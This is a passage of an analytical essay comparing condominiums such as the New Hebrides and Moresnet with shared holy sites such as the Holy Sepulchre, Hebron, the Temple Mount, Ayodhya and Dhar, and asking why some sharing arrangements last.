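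A Joint Court sat above the two national systems, with a British judge, a French judge and a neutral presiding judge chosen by the King of Spain. The neutral post fell vacant around the start of the Second World War, and Britain and France never refilled it. The court was meant to break ties, but it had only one British and one French judge for the last four decades of the condominium.

The islanders, who were most of the population, belonged to neither the British nor the French system. The two powers governed them jointly, but they could not become British or French by living there, so they had no citizenship. They did not elect an assembly for the whole territory until 1975. Europeans claimed a large share of the land, and the Joint Court registered many of their titles. Land became the main grievance of the independence movement that formed in the 1970s under Walter Lini, an Anglican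 priest.

Britain wanted to leave the islands. France was more reluctant, partly because it feared that independence would set an example for its nearby colony of New Caledonia. The two powers had also run rival schools in their own languages, and the political parties divided largely by language too. Lini's mainly English-speaking party won 26 of 39 seats in the November 1979 election.

In May 1980 a movement led by Jimmy Stevens seized the main town on the island of Espiritu Santo and declared independence, with help from some French settlers and from American libertarians who hoped to found a tax-free state. Neither Britain nor France could lawfully put down the revolt without the other, and they disagreed about whether to try. They eventually sent a joint force, but it left the rebels in place. Vanuatu became independent on 30 July with part of its territory still in revolt. Its prime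 minister, Walter Lini, brought in troops from Papua New Guinea, who ended the revolt within weeks. At least two people died in that year's unrest, a politician on the island of Tanna and Stevens's son.

Samuels calls the New Hebrides the best example of a colonial condominium and praises its long life and its "effectiveness in incorporating local traditions". He argues that distant rulers left islanders more room to govern themselves. He mentions independence but not the revolt. His reading is fair as an account of relations between Britain and France, which shared the islands for 74 years without fighting each other. It is much harder to defend as an account of self-government, because islanders had no citizenship or vote, even if their rulers left them alone. The revolt also showed that the two powers had no working procedure for an emergency in which they wanted different outcomes.

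### Moresnet and Sudan

Moresnet was shared even though it was neither remote nor worthless. After the Napoleonic Wars, Prussia and the Netherlands disagreed about where a treaty had put their border near Aachen. A valuable zinc mine lay in the disputed strip. In 1816 they divided the surrounding land and put the mine and its village under joint administration. Belgium took over the Dutch role when it became independent in 1830.

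The rulers avoided many arguments by keeping the French codes already in force in 1815, which remained valid until both governments agreed to change them. Residents could bring civil cases in a Belgian or a Prussian court, paid low taxes, and imported goods from both countries without duty. Two royal commissioners ran the territory at first and later appointed a mayor. Workers who moved there kept their nationality and remained subject to their home country's criminal law. The original inhabitants, fewer than 500 people, were joint citizens who owed military service to neither state and could choose which country's laws applied to them.

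The mine eventually ran out of zinc, but neither state gave up its claim. Around 1900 Prussia became more aggressive and was accused of obstructing the administration to force a decision. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 and annexed Moresnet in 1915, and the Treaty of Versailles gave it to Belgium in 1919.

Britain and Egypt formally ruled Sudan together for 57 years, from 1898 to 1955, but the sharing was largely a fiction. Both flags flew over the country. However, Britain was occupying Egypt when it set up the arrangement, and in 1898 it told the Egyptian government that it expected British advice on Sudan to be followed. British officers held the senior posts, and the first three governors also commanded the Egyptian army. After an assassin killed the governor-general in Cairo in 1924, Britain expelled the Egyptian troops from Sudan.

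### Do frontier condominiums fail sooner?

Samuels claims that condominiums on a shared frontier have generally not lasted as long as colonial ones. He sensibly argues that neighbours have to deal with border crossings, currency flows, nationality and voting, which bother distant rulers less. The table lists the main cases from his survey and adds Pheasant Island.

| Territory | Joint rulers | Years | How joint rule ended |
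|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Bishop of Urgell and Foix, later France | 1278–1993 | Sovereignty passed to the Andorrans |
| Pheasant Island | France and Spain | 1856 to the present | Still in force |
| Moresnet | Prussia and the Netherlands, later Belgium | 1816–1919 | World war |
| Sakhalin | Russia and Japan | 1855–1875 | Exchange of territory |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Austria and Prussia | 1864–1866 | War between the rulers |
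| New Hebrides | Britain and France | 1906–1980 | Independence and a revolt |
| Canton and Enderbury Islands | Britain and the United States | 1939–1979 | Independence as part of Kiribati |
| Sudan | Britain and Egypt | 1898–1955 | Independence |
| Samoa | Germany, Britain and the United States | 1889–1899 | Feud over the succession, then partition |

There are too few cases to support a general rule about whether colonial or frontier condominiums last longer. Three of the cases Samuels treats as frontier condominiums, Moresnet, Sakhalin and Schleswig-Holstein, lasted 103, 20 and 2 years, an average of about 42. His two clear colonial cases, the New Hebrides and the Canton and Enderbury Islands, lasted 74 and 40 years, an average of 57. Samuels calls Samoa a false condominium because the three powers there did not hold sovereignty, but if it counts as colonial, the colonial average falls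 to about 41 and the difference disappears. If Andorra counts as a frontier case, the frontier average rises to 210. The longest and shortest cases are both on frontiers.

The arrangements also ended for different reasons. The three longest colonial and semi-colonial ones ended when the territories became independent, as European empires were breaking up everywhere, so their ending is little evidence of whether the partners could have gone on sharing.

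James Schneider, a legal scholar whom Samuels quotes at length, doubts that condominiums can yield general rules, because each case is too peculiar. He sees them as feudal leftovers or emergency measures. Samuels replies that critics blame condominium for the failures of other arrangements, such as League of Nations mandates, in which no state was sovereign. These do differ legally, but Samuels also excludes Samoa as falsely labelled and attributes part of Sudan's failure to rulers who behaved as caretakers. If failed condominiums can usually be reclassified as not proper ones, the remaining record will look good whatever happened. Schneider's scepticism about general rules fits this small and untidy set of cases better, although Andorra and Moresnet count against his view that condominium is only ever a stopgap.

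### Why some held

Low value partly explains which condominiums lasted. Pheasant Island was not worth fighting over, and medieval Andorra was a set of poor valleys. Moresnet is an exception, since Prussia and its neighbour peacefully shared a working zinc mine there for decades, and Prussia became more demanding after the zinc had gone. Whether shared rule lasts seems to depend on how much one ruler would gain by excluding the other. Both sides could profit from the Moresnet mine under the agreed rules, but Kiel was worth more to Prussia as a naval base that it alone controlled.

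The balance of power also only partly explains which condominiums lasted. Prussia attacked Austria in 1866 when it thought it could win, and Germany absorbed Moresnet as soon as it was at war with Belgium. But France could have overrun the bishop of Urgell at almost any time after 1589, and Andorra's condominium still survives. Prussia was always stronger than Belgium, yet they shared Moresnet until the war.

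Fearon's formula helps to reconcile these cases. Suppose that a strong ruler is certain to win, but that seizing the whole territory would make it lose the equivalent of 60% of the territory's value, mostly through trouble with other states. It would then prefer any share above 40% to seizure, so it has no reason to break an equal arrangement. If it would lose only 10%, it will demand at least 90%. A low-value territory is easier to share because the losses from the same quarrel are larger relative to the territory's value. Seizing Andorra would have meant a dispute with Spain over a few valleys. Prussia would have risked a European crisis over the single village of Moresnet, since the great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. By 1915 Germany was already fighting a European war, so annexing Moresnet brought it almost no further trouble.

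Distance by itself has no consistent effect on condominiums. It helped Britain and France avoid friction in the New Hebrides, but the trouble in Schleswig-Holstein arose because Prussia was nearby and Austria was far away. Austria could not easily defend its half, and Prussia had much more use for both halves.

Local self-rule does more to explain how joint rule ended than how long it lasted. Moresnet lasted a century even though its two rulers appointed the mayor. Andorra had had a representative council since 1419, so an established body could take over sovereignty when the co-princes gave it up, and the change was peaceful. The New Hebrides had almost no experience of self-rule when joint rule ended there in 1980. A local council also leaves the joint rulers fewer decisions to agree on. Two endings are not enough to prove that self-rule made the difference, especially since Andorrans,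 unlike New Hebrideans, had no rival school systems or large foreign landowners to quarrel about.

An agreed way to break ties is the feature negotiators can most easily copy, and the designs vary. Moresnet kept its old law unless both rulers agreed to change it, which was safe but left the territory with the laws of 1815. Samoa had a tribunal on which two of the three powers could outvote the third, but the shared government still collapsed after ten years. On the border streams that Prussia and the Netherlands shared, a Prussian court ruled against a Prussian miller because neither state could dispose of the water alone. In the Gulf of Fonseca, on the Pacific coast of Central America, an international court held in 1992 that El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua jointly own the waters beyond a three-mile coastal strip, unless they agree to divide them.

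These rules can settle disputes among partners who want to stay, but they do not stop a partner from leaving. When Austria appealed to the German Confederation, Prussia treated the appeal as grounds for invasion. The Andorran bishop's threat to abdicate is a milder example of the same problem.

Samuels proposes a model condominium with equal partners, clear published laws, local control of daily business, and courts that include outsiders. He also wants other states or international bodies to convince each partner that it could lose the whole territory if it broke the agreement. Much of the design comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied villages that had managed common pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. Ostrom chose long-lived successes in small communities whose members had similar needs. Because two sovereign states have no government above them,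 as villagers do, the model has to rely mostly on outside enforcement.

Some of his other requirements are doubtful. Samuels writes that condominium can succeed only between equals in authority, yet Andorra's lords were unequal for centuries. He cites an ancient treaty between Egypt and the Hittites as a precedent for outside help in resolving disputes, but admits in a footnote that the arrangement's exact area and features are unknown. He would prefer to try the model in the Kuril Islands, which Russia holds and Japan partly claims, and he sees the two countries' earlier joint possession of Sakhalin as a hopeful sign. But they ended that arrangement after twenty years with an exchange that gave Sakhalin to Russia and the Kurils to Japan. Of the recent proposals he lists, only the one for Brčko, in Bosnia, was adopted, and an arbitral tribunal imposed its terms.

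## Can rivals share one building for centuries? The Church of the Holy Sepulchre

The Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem stands on the sites where, according to Christian tradition, Jesus was crucified, buried and resurrected. The Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Roman Catholic churches share ownership of the building, with the Franciscan order representing the Catholics. The Copts, Syrian Orthodox and Ethiopians have smaller rights in and around it. On most nights, a man from a Muslim family locks about a dozen priests inside. *An AP reporter spends the night locked inside Jerusalem's holiest church* (Dell'Orto, 2026) describes him climbing a small ladder to reach the upper bolt, then passing the ladder back in through a slot in the door.

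A regime called the Status Quo governs this sharing by freezing each church's rights of possession and worship. It also covers the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem, the Tomb of the Virgin and the Chapel of the Ascension. The Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, has a separate arrangement.

### How an auction became a freeze

The Ottoman sultans ruled Jerusalem from 1517 and decided which church had precedence at the holy places. France lobbied them for the Catholics, while the patriarch in Constantinople, later with Russian help, lobbied for the Orthodox. Between 1630 and 1637 Sultan Murad IV moved precedence between the two churches six times. Bowman's *In dubious Battle on the Plains of Heav'n*, an anthropological study of the Holy Sepulchre, calls this a bidding war. Precedence rotated on no fixed schedule, and the church that held it could lose it to the next bribe.

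A 1740 treaty with France confirmed Catholic possession of nearly all of the building. In 1757, after the Orthodox provoked a riot inside it, the sultan gave them most of it. France asked him to restore the 1740 arrangement in 1850, and Russia threatened to withdraw its ambassador if the sultan agreed.

Sultan Abdulmejid replied with a decree, the *Imperial Firman of February 1852, Concerning the Christian Holy Places*, in which he denied that the Catholics had any exclusive right to the tomb, to Golgotha or to the church in Bethlehem. He ordered that "all these places must be left in their present state". The Orthodox, Catholics and Armenians would each keep a key to the Bethlehem church, but a key gave none of them the right to change anything. He also let the Catholics worship at the Tomb of the Virgin, which they had claimed to own, and let the Orthodox worship inside the Chapel of the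 Ascension, a Muslim building with a Muslim porter.

In *British and Israeli Maintenance of the Status Quo in the Holy Places*, Eordegian (2003) calls the decree a futile attempt to avoid a war. The quarrel helped cause the Crimean War, which began the next year. The powers that ended the war in 1856 promised to uphold the existing arrangements, and in the 1878 Treaty of Berlin they agreed that nobody could alter those arrangements without the signatories' consent. After that, a sultan who sold precedence to the highest bidder would have been breaking a treaty with the great powers.

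The firman is only about 1,000 words long in English and leaves out most of what the monks argue about. After Britain took Palestine in 1917, its officials found that the Ottoman records in Jerusalem had disappeared, so they worked out the rules from practice. *The Status Quo in the Holy Places* (Cust, 1929) records what each church did. In the preface, a senior official described the result as "one of the most fluid and imprecise codes in the world". Practice already differed from the firman. For example, the Catholics had never used their right to worship at the Tomb of the Virgin, and the Orthodox had never held their service inside the Chapel of the Ascension. The churches have never fully accepted Cust's account, but according to ECF's *Cust Report (The Status Quo in the Holy Places, 1929)*, the Israeli authorities still use it for Christian sites.

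### Why sweeping a step is a claim to own it

*The Holy Places*, a 1949 working paper by the United Nations Conciliation Commission for Palestine, sorts the property into five classes. The table adds examples from the Holy Sepulchre and the repair practice Cust recorded.

| Class of property | Example | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Common property of the three churches | The shrine over the tomb; the great dome | The three split the cost equally |
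| One church claims it all, the others claim a share | The dome over the Orthodox choir | The others demand to pay, and the claimant refuses their money |
| Two churches dispute ownership | The Chapel of St Nicodemus (Armenians and Syrian Orthodox) | Neither lets the other do the work or share the cost |
| One church has it, others may burn incense there | The Calvary chapels | The owner notifies the others |
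| One church has it, but it is part of the whole building | The Orthodox choir | The owner notifies the others of major changes |

The churches quarrel over who may pay a builder because, under the Status Quo, permission to repair a floor or roof implies exclusive possession of it. Hanging or changing a lamp or picture also implies possession of the wall or pillar behind it. Bowman connects the repair rule with an Ottoman principle that whoever repairs the roof of a house owns the house.

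Sensible people might let a roof leak under such a rule. Suppose the leak does 10 units of damage to each of two churches, and one offers to mend it alone. The second church would avoid the damage by agreeing, but it would also give its rival evidence of ownership. If that evidence makes the second church five percentage points more likely to lose a chapel worth 300 units, its expected loss is 15, so it refuses. If an outsider mends the roof, neither church gains evidence and both are better off.

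Cleaning works in the same way, since people usually clean what is theirs. In 1901 Catholic and Orthodox monks had a bloody fight over who should clean the lowest step of a staircase outside the church. The stairs belonged to the Catholics, but the step was barely higher than the courtyard, which the Orthodox swept. By 1929 the Catholics were sweeping the step every day at dawn, and the Orthodox sometimes swept it with the rest of the courtyard.

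Governments made the system workable by stepping in as outsiders. The British authorities did urgent repairs in disputed places themselves, without settling who would pay. Earlier, under Ottoman rule, the Catholics objected when the Orthodox replaced some broken window panes in Bethlehem. The government sent up a mason with another pane, and he pretended to break the Orthodox one.

Officials also arranged trades. When the Orthodox regilded the gates of their choir in 1922, officials let the Catholics redecorate one of their own chapels in return. A church that rejected a British ruling could lodge a formal protest, and officials would record that the Status Quo had not changed. The church could then obey the ruling without giving up its claim, which made losing much less serious.

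Two Muslim families look after the main door. The Judeh family holds the keys and the Nuseibeh family opens the door. In 1929 the churches paid 80 mils to have one half of the door opened and 180 for both, and the Nuseibehs kept two thirds of the money. This arrangement gives a third party custody of only the door, which one church could otherwise use to shut out the others. Cust knew of no dispute over opening or closing it.

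### A morning in the Grotto of the Nativity

The cave under the Church of the Nativity, where tradition places the birth of Jesus, has two altars. The Orthodox and the Armenians share the altar above a silver star that marks the spot, and only the Catholics use the altar at the manger. Abdullah Effendi Kardus, a former district officer in Bethlehem, described the usual morning schedule in an annexe to Cust's report.

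1. At 3 a.m. the Orthodox ring their bells, put their icon on the shared altar and pray in the choir above.
2. When they finish, the Armenians begin prayers in their own part of the church.
3. The Catholics ring a bell to warn the Armenians to finish burning incense in the cave. Five minutes later they come down and say Mass at the manger.
4. The Orthodox hold their liturgy at the shared altar and take their icon away.
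5. The Armenians put up their own icon, but wait while the Catholics say a second Mass.
6. The Armenians hold their service and remove their icon, and the Orthodox return for another.

The order depends more on bells than on the clock, so a late service delays the next one without cancelling it. Short turns also avoid much of the danger of rotating a throne or a province, because a church that overstayed would gain a few minutes and face the same rivals the next morning.

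The cleaning schedule is just as exact. The Orthodox dust the star every day and wash it on Mondays and Saturdays, and the Armenians wash it on Wednesdays and Fridays. If a lamp drips oil on the star after the Armenians have washed it, only the Orthodox may wipe up the oil. The Orthodox and the Catholics clean the floor on alternate days. The cloth that the Catholics hang on one pillar may not reach below a cross carved in the stone. Of the 53 lamps, 19 belong to the Catholics and 17 to each of the other two churches.

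Such detail seems less absurd given what happened without it. In 1847, according to Cust, the Orthodox stole the star because its inscription was in Latin, and the sultan had to replace it. The Ottomans stationed a guard in the cave, and the British kept one there.

### Fights, decay and the smaller churches

The rota has not stopped the monks from fighting. During the annual cleaning at Bethlehem in 1984, a Greek monk stood on a beam that belonged to the Armenians. Armenian monks reportedly knocked away his ladder, and the two sides fought with clubs and knives until the Israeli police separated them. At least one monk was badly hurt. Another Greek monk told Bowman that it had been the best day of his life, because he finally understood what it meant to be a defender of the holy places.

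In 2008 Greeks and Armenians fought twice at the tomb. A Greek monk guards the shrine and steps out each afternoon for a Catholic procession, but he stays inside during Armenian processions, and the Armenians tried to force him out. Bowman expects more such fights, because a church that wants to change a custom gains by making the current one intolerable.

Bowman uses these fights to answer Hassner and Hayden, who in his view treat conflict at shrines as an expression of what whole communities want. During 23 months of fieldwork in Jerusalem in the 1980s, he found that pilgrims mostly ignored one another. An elderly Cypriot woman might make the sign of the evil eye at a noisy group of French Catholics, but she soon went home. The fighting was among the monks, who live there and regard the place as their property. This evidence is persuasive about who fights, but it is a weaker reply to Hassner,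 because his theory rests on a community's need to control its sacred place, and the monks are trying to do that. All the parties are also Christians, and the rules of one church seldom forbid what another requires, so the case offers little evidence about whether two religions could share a building on the same terms.

Delay has probably damaged the building more than fighting has. Turkey, France and Russia shared the cost of rebuilding the great dome, which was finished in 1866 after fifteen years of diplomacy. An earthquake badly damaged the building in 1927, and the churches that share it could not agree on structural repairs to the dome for more than twenty years. In 1949 the king of Jordan, which then held the Old City, offered to do the work. The patriarchs feared that he would claim the church because he had repaired it, so they began to negotiate with one another.

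The freeze has been hardest on the smaller churches. The Georgians and Nestorians lost their quarters in the building because they could not afford the payments that Ottoman officials demanded, and the Ethiopians retreated to Deir al-Sultan, a monastery on the roof. The Status Quo came after these losses and made them permanent. The Copts own one small chapel, built against the back of the tomb in 1573. The Syrian Orthodox worship in the Chapel of St Nicodemus, which the Armenians also claim, and the chapel has decayed because neither will let the other repair it. The Ethiopians, Copts and Syrian Orthodox have no say in repairs or changes to the church as a whole.

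### Repairs the churches agreed on

The churches have cooperated more in recent years. They restored the shrine over the tomb in 2016–17, and by March 2024 work on the floor of the whole building had been under way for two years. Father Athanasius Macora, who has handled the Status Quo for the Franciscans for more than 25 years, explains in CNA's *What is the 'Status Quo' that governs some of Jerusalem's holiest sites?* (2024) that any change needs the agreement of all three major churches. He compares the Status Quo to a cease-fire.

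The work on the shrine accidentally settled an old argument over which church should collect the used candles from the iron supports around the tomb, because the builders removed the supports. During the floor repairs, the Franciscans had to use different stairs and entrances for their processions. The other churches would normally have refused, but they accepted the change after Macora talked to them. Restoring the toilets was harder because one church withheld its consent to get something else it wanted.

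Macora says much depends on the personalities of the church leaders. The shrine was already common property, which may also have helped, because repairing it together gave no church new evidence against another.

### Consent, habit or a stronger ruler?

The churches disagree about who owns the building. The Greek Orthodox Patriarchate of Jerusalem still claims "absolute sovereignty" there, and in Cust's time the Catholics wanted to return to the arrangement of 1740. The churches agree more about keeping the rules. In 1947 the Greek, Armenian and Coptic patriarchs asked a United Nations committee to preserve the Status Quo permanently. The Greeks had the most to gain from this, because the Status Quo had fixed the arrangements at a time when they favored the Greeks.

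Habit explains more, as events after 1917 show. The Russian Empire, the great patron of the Orthodox, collapsed that year, and in December Britain, a Christian power, replaced the Ottomans in Jerusalem. On Hayden's theory that rivals share a shrine only while neither can overcome the other, the Catholics should have regained ground. Britain instead kept the old division, having promised the League of Nations that it would preserve existing rights. The Status Quo also survived partly because nobody could agree on how to replace it. Britain planned a commission to settle the claims, but the plan failed because the Catholic states would not accept the proposed membership.

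A stronger ruler is part of the explanation, but the ruler must also have a reason to leave the division alone. Murad IV had enough power to impose a lasting division but preferred to keep selling precedence. The treaties of 1856 and 1878 gave the later sultans a reason to leave the division in place.

After taking the Old City in 1967, Israel broke up fights between the churches but declined to arbitrate between them. The main division still survived, and the churches agreed on major repairs. They may therefore need an outside power to stop violence more than they need one to settle their disputes.

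Israel did intervene in one case. At Easter 1970, while the Copts were at prayer in the church, the Ethiopians took over the stairway to Deir al-Sultan by changing its locks, and Israeli police kept the Copts away from the doors. The Supreme Court ruled that the Copts should have the stairway, chapels and monastery back, but the government left the Ethiopians in possession. Bowman cites archival research showing that Israel's prime minister had promised the Ethiopians the monastery after the 1967 war, hoping for an alliance with Ethiopia against Egypt. The sultans had also rewarded favourites when they had something to gain.

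A long-running dispute over Arnona, the municipal property tax, made the state's power over the churches an issue again in 2026. The churches own a great deal of land and by tradition have not paid the tax. They regard the demands for payment as an attack on a centuries-old status quo, while Israeli officials call the matter a routine financial one, according to Ecumenical News' *Holy land churches' heads say Israeli demands for property tax*. In July, The Catholic Herald's *Churches warn Jerusalem tax dispute threatens charitable work* reported the churches' warning that their charitable work was at risk. William Shomali, a Catholic bishop in Jerusalem, said he hoped for a compromise.

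The sultan did not mention taxes in the firman of 1852, so the tax dispute is about the churches' privileges under the state and does not test how they divide the building. It does give the three owners a common opponent, and it has revived the old habit of appealing to foreign patrons. In June the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, urged the churches to reject the tax and wrote to the Pope and the presidents of France and Russia, among others, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Filistin Devlet Başkanı Abbas'tan Kudüs'teki kiliselere "İsrail'in emlak vergisine karşı durun" çağrısı*.

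## Can a holy site be divided by days or by walls? Hebron, Jerusalem, Ayodhya and Dhar

Two religions that claim the same building can use different rooms or come on different days. Hassner lists both methods among the solutions that fail. Governments and courts have tried them at Hebron in the West Bank, on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and at Ayodhya and Dhar in India. These sites are a harder test than the Church of the Holy Sepulchre, where all the claimants are Christian and the police have mostly belonged to another faith.

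### Hebron: separate halls and exclusive days

The shrine at Hebron stands over a cave where, by tradition, Abraham, Isaac and Jacob are buried with their wives. Muslims call it the Ibrahimi Mosque and Jews call it the Cave of the Patriarchs. Jews base their claim on the biblical story in which Abraham buys the cave, and they remember that Muslim rulers barred them from the building for seven centuries until Israel captured the West Bank in 1967. Muslims answer that the building has been a mosque for most of the past fourteen centuries and that Israel is only an occupying power there.

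After 1967, Jews and Muslims both prayed in the Hebron shrine. In February 1994 Baruch Goldstein, a settler, shot dead 29 Muslims there at dawn prayers. An Israeli commission of inquiry recommended keeping Jewish and Muslim worshippers completely apart, and the army reopened the shrine in two parts. Muslims received the largest hall, which holds the monuments to Isaac and Rebecca, and Jews received the rooms on the other side. Each community has the whole building to itself on ten days a year, mostly festivals. Many Palestinians consider the division unjust because a Jewish gunman murdered Muslims at prayer and Muslims then lost much of their mosque.

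Israeli and Palestinian negotiators could not agree about the shrine, so their 1995 interim agreement left the army's division in place. Under the Hebron Protocol of 1997, the Palestinian Authority took over security in about 80% of the surrounding city, while the Israeli army stayed in the rest, which includes the shrine, several hundred settlers and some 35,000 Palestinians. Even there, the Palestinian-run municipality controlled planning and construction, as Aljamal (2026) reports in *Israel seizes powers over Hebron shrine from Palestinian Authority*. So it could refuse permission for building work on the Jewish side of the shrine.

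Israel removed that veto in June 2026. Its finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, gave the final approval and declared the whole agreement over. The Foreign Ministry contradicted him the same day, according to Religion News Service's *Israel signals status quo shake-up over Cave of the Patriarchs, Hebron*. The ministry said Israel had taken back only planning powers over the Jewish community and Jewish heritage sites, after the municipality had refused for years to cooperate. Noam Arnon, a spokesman for Hebron's Jews, said the change would not affect the Muslim side or Muslims' freedom to pray. The Palestinian president called the change a violation of signed agreements, and Hebron's mayor feared for access to the mosque.

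Israel soon began building a roof over the inner courtyard, which it said would shelter visitors. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Like walking into a cage’* (2026), the army stopped the call to prayer for more than three weeks during the work. The deputy mayor said soldiers no longer let Muslims stay in the courtyards. The army replied that it was maintaining the status quo for everyone who prays there. The account of the restrictions comes mainly from Palestinian officials and worshippers, but the roof itself shows a weakness of dividing a building by walls. Two groups that pray in separate halls still depend on whoever controls the roof, the gates and the loudspeakers.

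### The Temple Mount: one side prays and the other visits

Jews revere the Temple Mount as the site of their two ancient Temples and the holiest place in Judaism. Muslims call it the Haram al-Sharif, or Al-Aqsa, and regard the whole compound as a mosque, the third holiest in Islam. When Israel captured it in 1967, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had soldiers take the Israeli flag down from the Dome of the Rock. He left daily administration to the Waqf, the Islamic trust that Jordan funds, while Israel kept control of security. Only Muslims could pray there, though others could visit.

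The government soon had to enforce this rule against the army's own chief rabbi, Shlomo Goren. That August he led a group in prayer on the compound on Tisha B'Av, the fast that mourns the Temples, and ministers stopped him from doing it again. The Chief Rabbinate helped by ruling that Jews must not enter the compound, because nobody knew exactly where the Temple's innermost chamber had stood and a visitor might step on the spot while ritually impure. Hassner counts the 1967 arrangement as a success because political and religious leaders worked together. Most observant Jews stayed away because their rabbis told them to, so the police had few to turn back.

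Jordan, which had ruled the Old City until 1967, kept a role as custodian. In their 1994 peace treaty, Israel promised to respect that role at Jerusalem's Muslim shrines. But Jordan has no police at the site, so it can only protest, rally other governments or put the treaty at risk.

The ban on Jewish prayer was also easy to relax because it was never a law. Israel's Supreme Court accepted that Jews had a right to pray on the Mount but let the police restrict it to keep order. The police could therefore lift the restriction without asking parliament. Religious opposition to visits weakened too, as a growing number of nationalist rabbis permitted them from the 1990s. At the end of 2022 Itamar Ben-Gvir, a longtime campaigner for Jewish prayer at the site, became the minister in charge of the police.

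In January 2026 the police began letting Jewish visitors bring in a single printed page of prayers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish men permitted to pray on Temple Mount with prayer books*. On Tisha B'Av, 23 July, Ben-Gvir led a visit by more than 2,000 Israelis, many of whom prayed. Ynet's *Jordan accuses Israel of Temple Mount changes* (2026) reports that Jordanian officials called it the worst violation of the status quo in modern history. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Thousands of Settlers Perform Banned Religious Rituals Across Al-Aqsa* (2026) reports that visitors held rituals in areas previously reserved for Muslims. In August the police allowed some Jewish men to use prayer books for the first time.

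Israeli officials defended the July visit as religious freedom, according to i24NEWS's *Thousands of Jews visit Temple Mount for Tisha B'Av* (2026). This argument has some force, since the old rule forbids Jews to pray at their holiest site because of their religion. But Ben-Gvir went further, saying that Jews feel like "rightful owners" there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir visits Temple Mount on Tisha B'Av*. That is much closer to the Muslim fear that prayer is the first step towards taking the compound. Jordan's foreign minister, Ayman Safadi, warned that tampering with the arrangement could start a religious conflict across the Muslim world.

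A minister who wants to end such a rule has good reason to do it in small steps. Suppose that full prayer rights are worth 50 to him, and that granting them overnight would certainly cause a crisis, which he counts as a loss of 80. He would leave the rule alone. If he instead splits the change into ten steps worth 5 each, and each step has a one-in-twenty chance of causing the same crisis, the expected loss from a step is 4. That is less than the 5 he gains, so he takes the first step, and if nothing happens he takes the next. He never has a reason to stop, even though the chance of a crisis somewhere along the way is about 40%.

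Supporters of Jewish prayer describe the changes in similar terms. The journalist Arnon Segal called the August permission an experiment in "ensuring the Middle East doesn't lose its mind over this". The Jerusalem police commander said the trial of prayer books "didn't make noise", according to the Israeli journalist Sivan Tahel (2026) in *״אנחנו הריבון, גם בהר הבית״* ("We are the sovereign, on the Temple Mount too").

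Tahel found that the rules had changed without a government decision or a parliamentary vote, while Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu insisted that they had not changed. Some Muslims said that police had asked them not to come in the mornings, when Jews visit. The scholar Eran Tzidkiyahu describes the result as a de facto division of the compound by time and space. Palestinians and Jordanians have feared such a division for years, partly because of Hebron.

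On the eve of Israel's October election, Ben-Gvir led afternoon prayers on the Mount. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, eight short of a majority. The visits have continued since. *Dozens of colonists storm Al-Aqsa Mosque* (2026), by the official Palestinian news agency WAFA, describes Jewish rituals under police protection on 10 November.

### Ayodhya: a railing, three shares and one winner

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at Ayodhya in northern India, on the spot where a sixteenth-century mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood until 1992. Muslims regarded it as a lawful mosque whatever had stood there before. After violence in the 1850s, British officials divided the site with a railing. Muslims prayed in the mosque and inner courtyard, and Hindus worshipped at a platform in the outer courtyard.

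This division lasted for about ninety years. In 1885 a Hindu priest sued for permission to build a temple on the platform, and the courts refused to change the arrangement. When rioters damaged the mosque's domes in 1934, the British authorities had the domes repaired and fined the local Hindus.

The arrangement ended soon after the British left. One night in December 1949, a group of Hindus placed idols of Ram inside the mosque. The state government told the district magistrate, K. K. Nayar, to remove them. He refused, saying removing them would cause bloodshed. He later sat in parliament for a Hindu nationalist party. Officials locked the building, which kept Muslims out, but let a Hindu priest tend the idols.

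On 6 December 1992 a crowd demolished the mosque within hours, and police did little to stop it. The state government, which the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) controlled, had promised the Supreme Court that it would protect the building. About 2,000 people died in the riots that followed, most of them Muslims.

In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the disputed site at Ayodhya into three equal shares. One went to Ram Lalla, the infant Ram, since Indian law allows a deity to own property. The others went to the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order, and the Sunni Waqf Board, which represented the Muslims. None of the three had asked for a division, and all appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling the next year, so the division never took effect.

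In November 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously awarded the whole site to Ram Lalla and gave the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya. The judges held that placing the idols in 1949 and demolishing the mosque in 1992 were illegal, but they decided ownership largely on evidence of possession. Hindus could show long and continuous worship in the outer courtyard, but Muslims could not show that they alone had held the inner one before 1857. The judges also thought that splitting such a small plot would not bring lasting peace.

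Supporters of the ruling saw it as a lawful end to a dispute that had cost thousands of lives. Critics objected that the site went to the side whose supporters had destroyed the mosque. The ruling may also have encouraged similar claims. The Wire's *MP High Court Declares Bhojshala-Kamal Maula Complex a Temple* (2026) reports a spurt of cases against other Islamic buildings since 2019.

### Dhar: Tuesdays and Fridays

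Hindus and Muslims both claim an eleventh-century monument at Dhar, in Madhya Pradesh. Hindus call it the Bhojshala and believe it was a temple and school of the goddess Saraswati under King Bhoj. Muslims call it the Kamal Maula Mosque. They argue that no history of the period records the demolition of a temple there, and they cite a 1935 order in which the princely state of Dhar allowed Muslim prayer.

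In April 2003 the Archaeological Survey of India, the national agency that looks after ancient monuments, set a timetable for worship at Dhar. Hindus could worship on Tuesdays and hold ceremonies on Basant Panchami, a spring festival in honour of Saraswati. Muslims could pray on Fridays between 1 and 3 p.m. The order survived an early legal challenge, as a lawyer for the Muslim side pointed out in the Madhya Pradesh High Court's *W.P. No.10497 of 2022* (2024).

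The timetable gives both communities a right to the building at the same time when Basant Panchami falls on a Friday, which happens about one year in seven. It happened again on 23 January 2026, and Supreme Court Observer's *SC permits simultaneous prayers at Bhojshala-Kamal Maula site* (2026) describes how the judges dealt with it. The state's lawyer wanted the Muslims to wait until after 5 p.m. so that the Hindu ceremonies could continue from sunrise to sunset. The mosque committee's lawyer replied that Friday prayers had to take place before 3 p.m. and asked for only a minimum slot.

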